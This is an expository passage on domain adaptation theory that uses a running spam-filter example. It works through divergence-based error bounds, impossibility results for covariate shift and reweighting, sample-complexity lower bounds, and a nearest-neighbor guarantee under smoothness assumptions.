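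In *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues tested whether the estimate at least ranks sources correctly. They classified Amazon clothing reviews as positive or negative, using reviews of other products as the source. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated distance from clothing was 0.78 for books, 0.715 for DVDs, 0.447 for electronics and 0.336 for kitchen appliances. More distant sources led to higher error on clothing. The values for books and DVDs are above 0.5, the error of random guessing, so they make the bound useless, but they still helped predict which source would work better.

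### A factor of 2 and a correction

Published definitions of d differ by a factor of 2. The 2006 and 2010 papers define d as twice the largest difference, so it ranges from 0 to 2, and the 2010 bound uses ½·d. Feng and Tian leave out the 2, as the formulas here do. The two forms of the bound are equivalent.

A more serious problem with the 2006 bound is that it measures divergence over the regions where a single rule outputs 1, although its proof requires the regions where two rules disagree. Suppose H contains only two rules, "spam if the message has a link" and "spam if the sender is unknown". In the old mail, half the messages have both features and half have neither. In the new mail, half have only a link and half have only an unknown sender.

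Each rule marks half of the messages as spam in both domains, so the 2006 divergence is 0. If links are the true sign of spam, λ is also 0, and the unknown-sender rule has a source error of 0. The 2006 bound then puts that rule's target error at 0, but the rule is wrong about every new message. The two rules disagree on none of the old messages and all of the new ones, so if the divergence is measured on the regions where rules disagree, d is 1 and the bound holds. Blitzer and colleagues made this change, which they call "a small correction".

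### The term that needs target labels

The learner can estimate source error from labeled source data and d from unlabeled inputs, but it cannot estimate λ from these data. Suppose the new user's messages have the same distribution as the old users', so that d is 0, and H contains the old users' labeling. If the new user agrees with them about every message, λ is 0. If the new user labels every message the opposite way, every rule is wrong about each message in one domain or the other, so its two errors add up to 1 and λ is 1. The learner receives the same data in both cases.

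Ben-David and colleagues observe that estimating λ would require estimating the target error of h* independently of the source data. Anyone with enough target labels to do that would not need to adapt a source classifier. They also derive a bound for learners that have some target labels. They apply it to linear rules of VC dimension 1,601 with a combined divergence and joint error of 0.715, values chosen to resemble their review data. With more than about 3,130 labeled target examples, the bound is smallest if the learner ignores the source data, however much there is.

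Without target labels, the bound is a guarantee only if we assume that λ is small. The 2006 paper explicitly makes this assumption about domain adaptation. It is plausible for product reviews, because a classifier that counts words of praise and complaint should work for both books and deep fryers. It may be harder to justify for spam filtering, where a new user may have a different idea of what counts as spam.

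The size of λ depends on H as well as on the two domains. Even if all users agree about what is spam, λ can be large when no rule in H comes close to their labeling. Enlarging H can reduce λ, but it also adds pairs of rules that disagree, so d stays the same or grows. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the growth in d with mixed samples in which a linear classifier fails to separate source from target, but a nonlinear one separates them fairly well.

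### An informative case and a useless one

Suppose the old users' familiarity scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A slightly larger share of the new user's mail comes from people they know, so 60 percent of it has a score of 0.5 or more, and the scores are spread evenly within each half of the range. The interval from 0.5 to 1 has probability 0.5 in S and 0.6 in T. The difference is no larger for any other interval, so d is 0.1.

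Let the correct threshold be 0.5 for the old users and 0.45 for the new one. The threshold 0.5 has the smallest joint error. It makes no errors on S and misclassifies the 4 percent of T that lies between 0.45 and 0.5, so λ is 0.04. If the learner chooses 0.51, its source error is 0.01, and the bound on its target error is 0.01 + 0.1 + 0.04 = 0.15. The actual target error is 0.052, so the bound is about three times too large, but it is still informative.

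The new user who hears only from half-known senders has scores from 0.4 to 0.6, while the old users' scores are spread evenly over the rest of the range. The interval from 0.4 to 0.6 has probability 0 in S and 1 in T, so d is 1. If the correct threshold is 0.4 in both domains, λ is 0. A learner that settles on 0.39 has a source error of 0.0125, so the bound is 1.0125, which excludes nothing because no error can exceed 1. If the correct threshold is 0.6 instead, the source error, d, λ and the bound stay the same, but the learner's target error is 1 instead of 0.

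### The discrepancy bound of 2009

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, replaced the single rule h* with two rules, the best one on the source, b_S, and the best one on the target, b_T. Their bound is

err_T(h) ≤ err_T(b_T) + dis_S(h, b_S) + dis_S(b_S, b_T) + d.

The proof again uses the triangle inequality. The target error of h is at most err_T(b_T) + dis_T(h, b_T). Measuring this disagreement on S instead of T changes it by at most d, and applying the triangle inequality through b_S then splits dis_S(h, b_T) into the theorem's two middle terms. The paper's proof goes through b_S before switching from T to S, which leaves the disagreement between b_S and b_T measured on the target. The order given here yields the theorem as stated in the paper.

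If the same rule is best in both domains, the 2009 bound is never larger than the 2010 bound. Suppose the learner finds that rule, the rule is wrong on 10 percent of each domain, and d is 0. The 2009 bound is then 10 percent, as the ordinary guarantee would be, and the 2010 bound is 30 percent.

The 2010 bound can also be smaller. Suppose a rule misclassifies 1 percent of each domain, while b_S is perfect on S and b_T is perfect on T but misclassifies 30 percent of S. The joint error λ is then at most 0.02, but the disagreement between b_S and b_T on the source is 0.30. Both bounds still require target labels, since no one can identify b_T without them. Most of the bounds in the survey by Redko and colleagues contain a term that the learner cannot estimate.

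The main extension, by Mansour and colleagues, is to other kinds of error. They define the *discrepancy distance* as the largest difference between source and target in the average loss between the predictions of two rules. This equals d when the loss counts wrong labels, but the definition also covers problems such as predicting a number, and the bound holds for any loss that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. They estimate the discrepancy using the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels. It can give tighter results than the VC dimension because it depends on the sample.

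They also study weighting source examples unequally to reduce the discrepancy, and they prove a limit on how much this can help. If some disagreement region contains a share p of the target sample and no source examples, the discrepancy between the samples is at least p under any weights. For the half-known senders, p is 1, so weighting cannot help.

### Large bounds and successful learners

A learner can succeed even when the bound is above 1. Suppose the old users' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.8, and the new user hears only from close contacts, with scores from 0.8 to 1. The correct threshold is 0.5 for everyone. Again d is 1 and λ is 0, and a learner that picks 0.49 has a source error of 0.0125, so the bound is 1.0125, as it was for the half-known senders. But ERM makes no errors on this target once it has seen a single legitimate message in the training data. Any threshold that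 classifies that message correctly is at or below its score, and so labels all the new mail legitimate.

The bound cannot distinguish the two cases because d covers every pair of rules in H, including pairs that the source labels exclude. The rules that fit the source data all agree about the target for the close contacts but disagree for the half-known senders, where the two-worlds argument shows that no learner has a guarantee.

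A large λ does not prove failure either. Blitzer and colleagues point out that if the target labels are exactly the reverse of the source labels, the source data contain all the information needed to label the target. A classifier trained on them in the usual way will do badly on the target, but a learner that knew about the reversal could flip its predictions.

The bounds of 2006 to 2010 therefore left open whether a better learner, perhaps one that makes better use of the unlabeled target inputs, could succeed without a small d or a small λ. Answering that question requires a theorem about all learners, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues addressed it in their 2010 impossibility paper.

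## Why covariate shift does not guarantee success

*Covariate shift* is the assumption that two domains differ only in how often each input occurs, so that every input has the same probability of each label in both. For a spam filter, the new user receives a different mix of mail but would mark any given message as the old users would. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, treats covariate shift as a simple case of dataset shift, which it defines as any difference between training and use in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits the idea to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira and lists applications including speaker identification, brain-computer interfaces and spam filtering.

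Ben-David and colleagues proved in their 2010 impossibility paper that covariate shift does not guarantee successful domain adaptation, even together with a small divergence d or a small joint error λ. Labels for old mail may therefore not be useful for new mail, even if the correct answer for a message never changes.

### The case for reweighting

Under covariate shift, a learner can try to make old mail stand in for new mail by counting some old messages more than others. This method is called *importance weighting*, or reweighting. Let S(x) and T(x) be the probabilities of input x in the two domains, and let e(x) be the probability that a rule h mislabels x. Then

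err_T(h) = Σ T(x)·e(x) = Σ S(x)·w(x)·e(x), where w(x) = T(x)/S(x).

*Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (2021) gives the identity for any loss function. The identity relies on covariate shift because e(x) has to be the same in both domains. If newsletters make up 2 percent of the old mail and 10 percent of the new, each newsletter in the training data counts five times.

The identity also requires S(x) > 0 wherever T(x) > 0. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) lists this condition separately from covariate shift. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that when the condition fails, the learner may have no consistent estimate of a rule's target error without further assumptions.

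Reweighting mainly helps when the class of rules is too simple to contain the true labeling. In a chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Kanamori and Shimodaira show that in this case ordinary maximum likelihood estimation is heavily biased under covariate shift, and that weighting removes the bias as the sample grows. With a finite sample, the weighted estimate tends to vary more than the unweighted one, so weighting can still be the worse choice.

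### What it means for a condition to suffice

For Ben-David and colleagues, a learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its target error is within ε of that of the best rule in H. A yes-or-no condition such as covariate shift *suffices* if a single learner succeeds on every pair of domains satisfying it, using m labeled source examples and n unlabeled target inputs, where m and n may depend on ε and δ but not on the domains. Divergence and joint error are numbers, so "small" needs a cutoff. A small value suffices if, for every ε and δ, the learner also has a cutoff above zero such that it succeeds on every pair of domains whose value is below the cutoff. To prove that a small divergence d does not suffice, one therefore has to show that, for every cutoff, every learner fails on some pair of domains whose divergence is below it.

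The paper considers a small d, a small λ and covariate shift as candidate assumptions. The talk *No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Transfer Learning* (2010) sets out the two questions behind this choice: which kinds of similarity between tasks yield useful error bounds, and whether using unlabeled target inputs can improve on training a rule on the source alone.

### Twelve alternating points

Suppose familiarity scores are integers from 0 to 11. The old users' mail has only odd scores, all equally common, and every message is legitimate. The new user's mail has only even scores, also equally common, and every message is spam. Covariate shift holds because no score occurs in both domains, so no score has conflicting labels. The shared labeling rule marks even scores as spam and odd scores as legitimate.

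Source and target points alternate along the scale, so any interval contains at most one more point from one domain than from the other. Each point has probability 1/6, so an interval's probability differs by at most 1/6 between the two domains, and d is 1/6.

To find λ, we can start with the threshold 0, which marks nothing as spam. Its source error is 0 and its target error is 1, so they sum to 1. Raising the threshold past the score 0 corrects one of the six kinds of new message and lowers the sum to 5/6. Raising it past the score 1 misclassifies one of the six kinds of old message and brings the sum back to 1. The sum keeps alternating between 5/6 and 1 up to the top of the scale, so λ is 5/6.

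The threshold 0 fits the old mail perfectly, and the bound err_S(h) + d + λ on its target error is 0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1. Its actual target error is also 1, so the bound is exact here. The difficulty appears only in λ, since the source and target each have a perfect threshold, but not the same one.

Ben-David and colleagues place the points on the unit interval at a spacing of ξ and state that d is ξ and λ is 1 − ξ. These values are right only up to a constant factor. For the twelve points, ξ is 2/23, which would make d about 0.09 and λ about 0.91. The true values are 0.17 and 0.83, and d doubles to 0.33 in the paper's own convention, which includes a factor of 2. The difference does not affect the argument, because with k points in each domain, d is 1/k and λ is 1 − 1/k, so adding points still makes d as small as one likes.

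### Covariate shift with a small divergence

One of the paper's two theorems concerns any class H whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs, such as a class of finite VC dimension on an infinite set. For every ε above zero, there are a labeled source S and a distribution of target inputs such that, for every learner and all sample sizes m and n, some labeling of the inputs has these properties:

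1. The divergence d is at most ε.
2. Covariate shift holds.
3. With probability at least 1/2, the learner's target error is at least 1/2.

The proof for thresholds uses the alternating points, with k large enough that 1/k is at most ε, and compares two worlds. The old mail is all legitimate in both, while the new user's messages are all spam in one and all legitimate in the other. The learner gets the same labeled old messages and the same unlabeled scores from the new inbox in both worlds. By the two-worlds argument, its errors in the two worlds add up to 1 for every sample, and therefore in at least one world its error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. Some threshold is perfect on the target in each world, so the learner also fails compared with the best threshold in H.

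For other classes, one can split a large finite set of inputs at random into a source half and a target half. If the VC dimension is finite and the set is large enough, every region where two rules disagree will almost certainly contain nearly the same share of each half, just as a large sample represents every interval well. The construction fails for a class that can label the set in every possible way, because two of its rules disagree on exactly the target half, which makes d equal to 1. The theorem's third property concerns the error itself, so it amounts to failure relative to H only when H has good rules for both labelings, as the thresholds do.

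Both worlds satisfy covariate shift, but they differ in λ. In the spam world λ is 1 − 1/k, and in the legitimate world it is 0, because one threshold classifies everything as legitimate and is correct in both domains. Assuming that λ is small would exclude the spam world, and a learner could then safely copy the old users' labels.

With unlimited data, a learner would know the input distributions of both domains exactly, along with the labeling rule on the support of the source, which is the set of inputs the source can produce. It would still know nothing about the labels outside that support (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025, *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that making the two sets of inputs look alike, as some methods try to do, cannot create labels where the source has no information.

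Dong and colleagues also replace the worst case with an average over a known distribution of worlds, because they think worst-case analysis gives too much weight to hard but rare cases. If the legitimate world has probability 0.9 and the spam world 0.1, the best learner labels all the new mail legitimate and has an average error of 10 percent. If the worlds are equally probable, no learner has an average error below 50 percent. The data are the same in both worlds, so they cannot change these probabilities, and the lower error in the first case comes entirely from the prior probabilities.

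### Covariate shift with a small joint error

The other theorem replaces the small d with a small λ. It applies to any class H that has, on some set A of inputs, at least three different spam regions, each containing the one before it. Thresholds qualify because raising a threshold only adds to the messages it marks as spam. Linear classifiers in any number of dimensions also qualify. For every ε above zero, there are again a source and a distribution of target inputs such that every learner, at all sample sizes, has a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2 under some labeling. This time covariate shift holds and λ is at most ε.

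The example of the half-known senders already proves this for thresholds. In each of the two possible worlds, the correct threshold (0.4 in one, 0.6 in the other) makes no errors in either domain, so λ is 0. Covariate shift holds because the two domains share no scores.

Two inputs are enough to prove the general case. Take three rules from the chain, with narrow, middle and wide spam regions. Let x be an input in A that the middle rule marks as spam and the narrow rule does not, and let z be one that the wide rule marks as spam and the middle rule does not. The source produces only x, always labeled spam, and the target produces only z. The middle and wide rules both label x correctly. If z is legitimate, the middle rule is perfect in both domains, and if z is spam, the wide rule is perfect in both. In either case λ is 0 and covariate shift holds. The learner gets the same data in both cases,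 x labeled spam and z without a label, so any label it gives z is wrong in one of them.

The divergence in this example is 1, its maximum, because the middle and wide rules always agree on the source and never on the target. Mansour and colleagues prefer to replace λ with the disagreement on the source between the best source rule and the best target rule, but that disagreement is also 0 here, so the replacement does not help either.

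### When reweighting helps and when it harms

For this second theorem, Ben-David and colleagues use a more elaborate construction that also shows how reweighting can fail. It starts from a case where reweighting works well. Suppose the old users' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Messages with scores below 0.7 are spam, those from 0.7 to 0.9 are legitimate, and those above 0.9 are spam again, perhaps because forgers copy the addresses of people's closest contacts. No threshold rule can represent this pattern. The best threshold for the old mail is 0.7, which misclassifies only the top tenth of the scores, while a threshold of 1 misclassifies the fifth of the mail that is legitimate.

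The new user's scores are spread evenly from 0.9 to 1, and all of these messages are also spam, as covariate shift requires. With a large sample of old mail, ERM chooses a threshold near 0.7 and classifies every new message as legitimate, so its target error is 1. Reweighting gives weight 10 to the old messages with scores above 0.9 and weight 0 to the rest. The messages with nonzero weight are all spam, so the learner puts its threshold above them, and its target error shrinks toward 0 as the sample grows. With 1,000 old messages, about 100 have scores above 0.9, and the target error is around 1 percent.

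Now suppose the old mail and the new user's scores stay the same, but every new message is legitimate because it really comes from one of the user's closest contacts. ERM still chooses 0.7 and now makes no errors on the target. Reweighting again gives all the weight to the old forgeries, puts the threshold above them and calls every new message spam, so its error approaches 1. The divergence is 0.9 in both cases, and λ changes only from 0.2 to 0.1. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it has no basis for deciding whether to reweight.

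The second case violates covariate shift, which the justification for importance weights assumes, because at a score of 0.95 old messages are spam and new ones are legitimate. Placing the scores on alternating points avoids this violation. Above 0.9, let the old users' scores fall only on odd multiples of 0.0001 and the new user's scores only on even multiples. No score then occurs in both domains, so covariate shift holds whether the new mail is spam or legitimate.

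The exact weights no longer exist, because the new user's scores have probability zero in the old mail. A method can still weight the old scores to resemble the new ones, as Mansour and colleagues proposed in 2009. There are 500 points of each kind above 0.9, so weighting reduces the divergence between source and target from 0.9 to only 0.002. If the new mail is legitimate, however, weighting also raises their joint error λ, which the learner cannot observe, from 0.1 to about 1. Methods that estimate the ratio T(x)/S(x) by smoothing over neighboring scores will fail in the same way if they smooth more coarsely than the spacing of the points.

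Narrowing the bands of scores makes λ arbitrarily small in both cases, which gives the paper's proof of the theorem. These examples do not contradict the identity err_T(h) = Σ S(x)·w(x)·e(x), which holds under covariate shift with exact importance weights w(x) when the source covers the target.

### Which pairs of assumptions suffice

| Assumptions | Enough for a guarantee? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
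| Small d and small λ | Yes | The bound err_S(h) + d + λ holds for ERM |
| Covariate shift and small d | No | Alternating points with opposite labels |
| Covariate shift and small λ | No | Half-known senders |
| All three | Yes | Small d and small λ already suffice |

With enough source data, ERM has a source error only slightly above that of the best rule in H, which is at most λ. Its target error is therefore at most 2λ + d, plus a sampling term. If d, λ and the sampling term are each 0.01, the target error is at most 0.04. This calculation does not assume covariate shift. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is "in a sense irrelevant in this setting", because it cannot replace either of the other assumptions and is redundant when both hold.

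The covariate shift assumption helps when the source covers the target well, because labels learned on the source then apply to the same inputs in the target. Redko and colleagues add that the situation can change drastically when the learner has some labeled target data.

The titles of the two theorems refer to the "necessity" of a small d and a small λ. A small d is necessary only in the sense that the other assumptions on the list do not suffice without it. In the second reweighting example, ERM made no errors on the new mail even though d was 0.9. An assumption not on the list might take the place of a small d.

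### The objection from disjoint supports

In all these proofs, the source never produces the target's inputs. Researchers who rely on covariate shift usually assume that it does at least sometimes, so the theorems might seem to refute a position that few people hold. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) raises a similar objection to a hardness proof by Ben-David and co-authors, which also uses two distributions with no inputs in common, and concludes that domain adaptation is more promising than common accounts of that proof suggest.

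Ben-David and colleagues answer that the examples behave as before if every input that had zero probability is given a very small one. Suppose that, in the example of the alternating points, a share η of the old mail has even scores, with the same labels that the new user would give. The supports now overlap completely, and d and λ hardly change. A sample of m old messages contains no even score with probability (1 − η)^m, and the learner's data then look the same in both worlds. In one of the worlds, the learner therefore has an error of at least 1/2 with probability at least (1 − η)^m/2. With 1,000 old messages and η at one in 100,000, this bound is 49.5 percent.

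This conclusion is slightly weaker than the one for disjoint supports, where no amount of old mail helps in the worlds constructed. If η is above zero, a learner in any one of these worlds will eventually see an even score and learn its label. When η is one in 100,000, about 300,000 old messages give it a 95 percent chance of doing so. But a sufficient condition needs sample sizes that work in every world it permits, and for any sample size m, there is an η so small that m messages are too few. Covariate shift, a small d and shared support are therefore not sufficient together. Ruling out these worlds requires a lower limit on the *weight ratio* C, the smallest ratio of source probability to target probability over the inputs that the target can produce. In this example, C equals η.

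Shared support is also hard to check. When there are many more possible inputs than sampled ones, as with whole email messages, the same input will rarely appear in both the source and the target sample. Ben-David and colleagues, citing a discussion in the 2009 book on dataset shift, note that any labels in the two samples are then consistent with covariate shift. The learner therefore could not detect a violation even with target labels. When the domains do overlap, the learner can still need impractically large samples.

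When the source and target overlap only partly, the impossibility is partial too. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) considers procedures that must accept at least a share β of the target's inputs and certify an error of at most α on those they accept. If the share of the target outside the source's support exceeds 1 − (1 − α)β, then for every procedure there is a world in which all its certificates are false. Suppose a mail provider wants to accept 80 percent of the new mail with an error of at most 5 percent. The threshold is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.8, or 24 percent. If more than 24 percent of the new mail lies outside the support of the old, less than 76 percent lies inside, so a filter that accepts 80 percent must take more than 4 percent of the new mail from outside. That is more than 5 percent of the mail it accepts, and the labels of those messages could all be the opposite of what the filter predicts.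 The threshold does not depend on the number of training messages.

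## Overlap between domains and the cost of unlabeled target data

The worlds that Ben-David and colleagues used to show that covariate shift is no guarantee, and that reweighting can do harm, have a weight ratio at or near zero. A lower limit on the weight ratio excludes them. In symbols, it is

C = min S(x)/T(x), over all inputs x with T(x) > 0.

If C is 1/2, no message is more than twice as common in the new mail as in the old. C is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if every input has the same probability in both domains.

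Under covariate shift, a positive C ties the two errors of any rule h together. Let e(x) again be the probability that h mislabels x, which is the same in both domains. Since T(x) is at most S(x)/C,

err_T(h) = Σ T(x)·e(x) ≤ (1/C)·Σ S(x)·e(x) = err_S(h)/C.

Unlike the bound with d and λ, this one has no term that depends on a class of rules or requires target labels. When C is 1/2, a rule's error on the new mailbox is at most twice its error on the old one.

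### When some source error is unavoidable

If a class H contains a perfect rule for the source, the bound implies that a learner can keep its target error below ε by getting its source error below Cε. For a finite class, this takes ln(|H|/δ)/(Cε) labeled source examples and no target data. With 1,000 rules, 5 percent error and 99 percent confidence, lowering C from 1 to 1/2 raises the number of examples from 231 to 461. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* concludes more generally that a class learnable within one domain remains learnable across domains, with a number of examples that grows polynomially with 1/C.

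The bound weakens when the learner cannot reduce the source error to zero, as Ben-David points out. If the best available rule misclassifies 10 percent of the old mail and C is 0.2, the bound on its target error is 50 percent, which is no better than guessing.

*Learning with non-Standard Supervision* (Urner, 2013) gives an example in which this loss occurs with *halfspaces*, rules that divide the space of inputs with a line or plane and mark one side as spam. On the scale of sender familiarity, a halfspace is a cutoff that marks the mail either above or below it as spam. Suppose the old mail comes in equal thirds from strangers (score 0), half-known senders (0.5) and close contacts (1). The strangers' mail is spam, the half-known senders' mail is legitimate, and the contacts' mail is spam because forgers have copied their addresses. Half of the new user's mail comes from half-known senders,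 and the other half comes either entirely from strangers or entirely from the forged contacts.

Each of these two possible users has a halfspace that labels all their mail correctly, but no halfspace is right about all three kinds of message, so every halfspace is wrong about at least half of one user's mail. A learner that must choose a halfspace without seeing the new inbox therefore has, for at least one of the users, an error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. More old mail cannot help, because the learner may already have the correct label of every message. In this example C is 2/3 and the best halfspaces have a source error of 1/3, so the bound on their target error is 1/2, and they can reach that error.

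Unlabeled target inputs are necessary here, but seven messages from the new inbox are enough to identify its user with a probability above 99 percent. Urner proposes a general method for such cases. The learner finds an accurate rule of any form, uses it to label the target inputs, and then trains a halfspace on those labels. A learner that may output any rule could skip the last two steps and still label the three kinds of message correctly. But practitioners may want a halfspace or a small decision tree because it is fast or easy to interpret.

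### A perfect target rule and too few messages

The guarantee for zero source error assumes that the learner knows a class containing a perfect rule for the source. Ben-David and Urner (2012) proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that knowledge about the target can be almost useless without enormous samples, even though the target is where the learner has to perform.

Suppose the provider knows that the new address receives either only spam or only legitimate mail. The class then needs just two rules, "everything is spam" and "nothing is spam". Its VC dimension is 1, and a single labeled message from the new inbox would identify the perfect rule. The learner instead gets s labeled source examples and t unlabeled target inputs. Let N be the number of possible inputs, and let ε + δ be less than 1/2. Then no learner can guarantee a target error of at most ε with probability at least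 1 − δ if

s + t < √((1 − 2(ε + δ))·N),

even if covariate shift holds and C is at least 1/2.

For a trillion possible inputs and ε = δ = 0.1, the right side is √(0.6 × 10¹²), or about 775,000. A variant of the formula in Urner's thesis raises this to about 833,000. A trillion is a small number of inputs. There are 2⁶⁴ black-and-white images of 8 by 8 pixels, and the bound for them is about 3.3 billion samples. For images of 16 by 16 pixels, it is about 2.6 × 10³⁸.

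### Which of two samples does a third resemble?

Ben-David and Urner derive the result from a statistical puzzle called the *Left/Right problem*. Someone draws one sample from a distribution P, another from a distribution Q, and a third from either P or Q. The task is to say which distribution the third sample came from. If P and Q are uniform over opposite halves of a large set, and the division is unknown, the only clue is an input that occurs in both the third sample and one of the others.

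This puzzle can be posed as a domain adaptation problem. Suppose a random half of the N possible messages are spam and the rest are legitimate, and the learner does not know the split. The old mail is spread evenly over all N messages and the new mail over one of the halves, so C is 1/2. The labeled spam and the labeled legitimate mail are the puzzle's first two samples, and the new inbox is the third.

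Small samples fail because the new messages are unlikely to match any labeled ones. Suppose, in the learner's favor, that it gets s different labeled messages from each half and t unlabeled new messages, and must then label one further new message. Each of the t + 1 new messages matches a labeled one with probability s/(N/2), so the chance of any match is at most 2s(t + 1)/N. Without a match, the data are equally probable whether the new mail is spam or legitimate, so the learner mislabels the further message with probability 1/2.

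If s and t add up to 775,000 and N is a trillion, the chance of a match is at most 30 percent, however the total is split between s and t. The learner therefore mislabels the further message with probability at least 35 percent on average over all the ways to divide the messages, and so the probability is at least that high for some division. A learner that met the guarantee with ε = δ = 0.1 would mislabel the message with probability at most 20 percent.

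The square root appears for the same reason as in the birthday problem, where 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not. The chance of a match depends on the number of pairs, which here is the product of the two sample sizes. Samples of square-root order are also enough in this example. With about 1.5 million labeled old messages and 1.5 million unlabeled new ones, the learner has a 90 percent chance of finding a match, and it can then give the whole inbox the label of the matching message.

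### Paying with unlabeled messages

By the same counting argument, a learner can make up for having fewer labels with more unlabeled messages. At the accuracy used above, s(t + 1) must be at least 0.3·N. If there are a trillion possible messages, a learner with no unlabeled new messages needs at least 300 billion labels, and one with 1,000 labels needs at least 300 million unlabeled new messages.

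Ben-David and Urner also prove that such a trade works in general. Their result assumes that covariate shift holds, C is above zero, and H has finite VC dimension and contains a perfect rule for the target. Their method discards every labeled source example whose input is not in the unlabeled target sample, then runs ERM on the rest. The perfect target rule makes no mistakes on the remaining examples, because the target produces all of their inputs. If the target sample is large enough to contain nearly everything the target is likely to produce, the discarded examples hardly matter, and any rule in H with a high target error will make mistakes on the remaining ones.

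According to the version in Urner's thesis, the number of labels this requires grows with the VC dimension of H and with 1/C², but does not depend on N. The unlabeled target sample must contain about 2N·ln(3N/δ)/ε inputs. For a trillion possible inputs and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 620 trillion.

Ben-David and Urner describe their upper bounds as "almost matching" the lower one. For this method, that is true only when the number of labels is fixed. In general, the lower bound on s + t grows with the square root of N, whereas the method's target sample grows slightly faster than N. With a fixed number of labels, the count above shows that the target sample must grow in proportion to N, so the method exceeds the minimum only by logarithmic and constant factors. No fixed number of labels suffices without unlabeled target data, so such data provably helps, but a target sample of 620 trillion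 messages is too large to collect.

### Is the hard case hard because of the shift?

*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* argues that the lower bound is not very informative about domain adaptation, because its worst case is already hard without any shift. Even if the new mail were spread over all N messages like the old mail, a learner would have to find out the label of nearly every message separately. With a trillion messages, it would need about 900 billion labels to reach 20 percent error. The paper argues that only problems learnable without a shift are relevant, and for these the bound err_S(h)/C gives a guarantee.

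The objection is right about the source task. But the target task in the example is trivial, and the lower bound shows that labeled old mail need not help even someone who knows that the new mail is all of one kind, though they might reasonably expect it to. The two results therefore differ in whether they assume the user knows a good class for the source or for the target. A spam-filter provider with many labeled messages can test whether some rule fits the old mail well, but it can't do the same for the new mail without target labels. Dong and colleagues take the 2012 theorem as a hint that the difficulty depends on which labelings can accompany a given pair of domains, which is part of their case for studying average rather than worst-case hardness.

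The lower bound also limits importance weighting. In the hard case, the weight T(x)/S(x) is 2 for every message in the new user's half and 0 for the rest. A learner that knew the weights could ignore the irrelevant half of the old mail and need only a few labels. Since no learner can succeed with small samples, no method can estimate the weights well enough from them. The paper that raised the objection proposes an algorithm that estimates the probability of every input in both domains, and its required sample size grows with the number of inputs. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives error bounds for estimates of weights that have no upper limit (the case where C is 0), but these bounds also hold only if the sample sizes meet certain conditions.

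### Overlap between regions instead of single inputs

A positive C is a strong assumption because the source must be able to produce every input that the target can. Urner gives the example of technical legal terms that occur in legal documents but never in news articles. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) considers X-rays from similar but different machines. Doctors would probably make the same diagnosis from either image, so covariate shift is plausible, but guarantees also require that the images overlap or that the labeling function has a known form. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* describes a lack of coverage as typical of many modern problems with high-dimensional inputs.

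Comparing the probabilities of regions instead of single inputs weakens the assumption. The weight ratio for a collection of regions, such as all intervals or all boxes, is the smallest ratio of source to target probability over the regions with nonzero target probability. If one mail system records familiarity in even thousandths and the other in odd thousandths, their pointwise C is 0, but their ratio for intervals 0.1 wide is close to 1.

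A learner can estimate this ratio from unlabeled data if the collection has finite VC dimension and we ignore regions that are very rare in the target. By Urner's theorem, about 5.1 million messages from each domain are enough to estimate the probability of every interval to within 0.01, with 99 percent confidence. This accuracy is enough to check the overlap on, for example, every interval that holds at least a tenth of the new mail.

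Overlap between regions does not help if the labels can change arbitrarily within a region. The alternating points in the proof for covariate shift overlap well in this sense, but neighboring points have opposite labels. The learner also needs to assume that nearby inputs usually have the same label.

### Smooth labelings

The strictest such assumption is that the labeling function is *Lipschitz*, meaning that the probability of spam changes by at most L times the distance between two messages. If every message is definitely spam or definitely legitimate, messages with opposite labels must be at least 1/L apart. The lower bound holds even under this assumption. Urner considers inputs with k features, each between 0 and 1, and a grid of points spaced 1/L apart. Any labeling of the grid satisfies the assumption, so the earlier theorem applies with N = (L + 1)^k. With twelve features and a spacing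 of 1/9, the grid has a trillion points.

Real classes are rarely so cleanly separated. *Probabilistic Lipschitzness*, which Urner, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David introduced in 2011, allows some inputs to lie close to the opposite class. When each input has a definite label, it sets a limit φ(r) on the probability that a random target input lies within distance r of one with the opposite label. If φ(r) falls quickly as r shrinks, messages are rare near the boundary between spam and legitimate mail.

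Under this assumption, the simplest of methods has a guarantee. The *nearest-neighbor* rule gives each new message the label of the most similar old one. If C is the weight ratio for boxes with sides of length γ, and the learner has m labeled source examples, its expected target error is at most

φ(γ√k) + 1/(2.718·C·m·γ^k).

The proof divides the input space into (1/γ)^k boxes with sides of length γ. Two points in the same box are at most γ√k apart, so if an old message lies in the same box as the new one, the nearest neighbor is within that distance and has the wrong label with probability at most φ(γ√k). The second term covers the case where no old message lies in the new message's box. A box of source probability p has target probability at most p/C, and m examples all miss it with probability at most e^(−pm). Since p·e^(−pm) is never more than 1/(em), each box contributes at most 1/(eCm),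 and summing over all the boxes gives the second term.

The method uses no target data. Redko and colleagues describe the corollary on sample sizes as the first positive result of its kind for learners without target data. The guarantee is weaker when labels are noisy, because the neighbor's label may be as unreliable as the new message's own. If a tenth of all labels are random errors, two identical messages have different labels 18 percent of the time.

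The number of features k appears as an exponent in the bound, so the guarantee requires a very large number of labeled messages unless there are few features. Suppose messages with opposite labels are always more than 0.2 apart, C is 1/2, and the average target error should be at most 10 percent. The bound then requires roughly 370 labeled messages for two features, 1.3 million for five, and 7 trillion for ten. Urner notes that this exponential growth is unavoidable, since it occurs even when source and target are the same.

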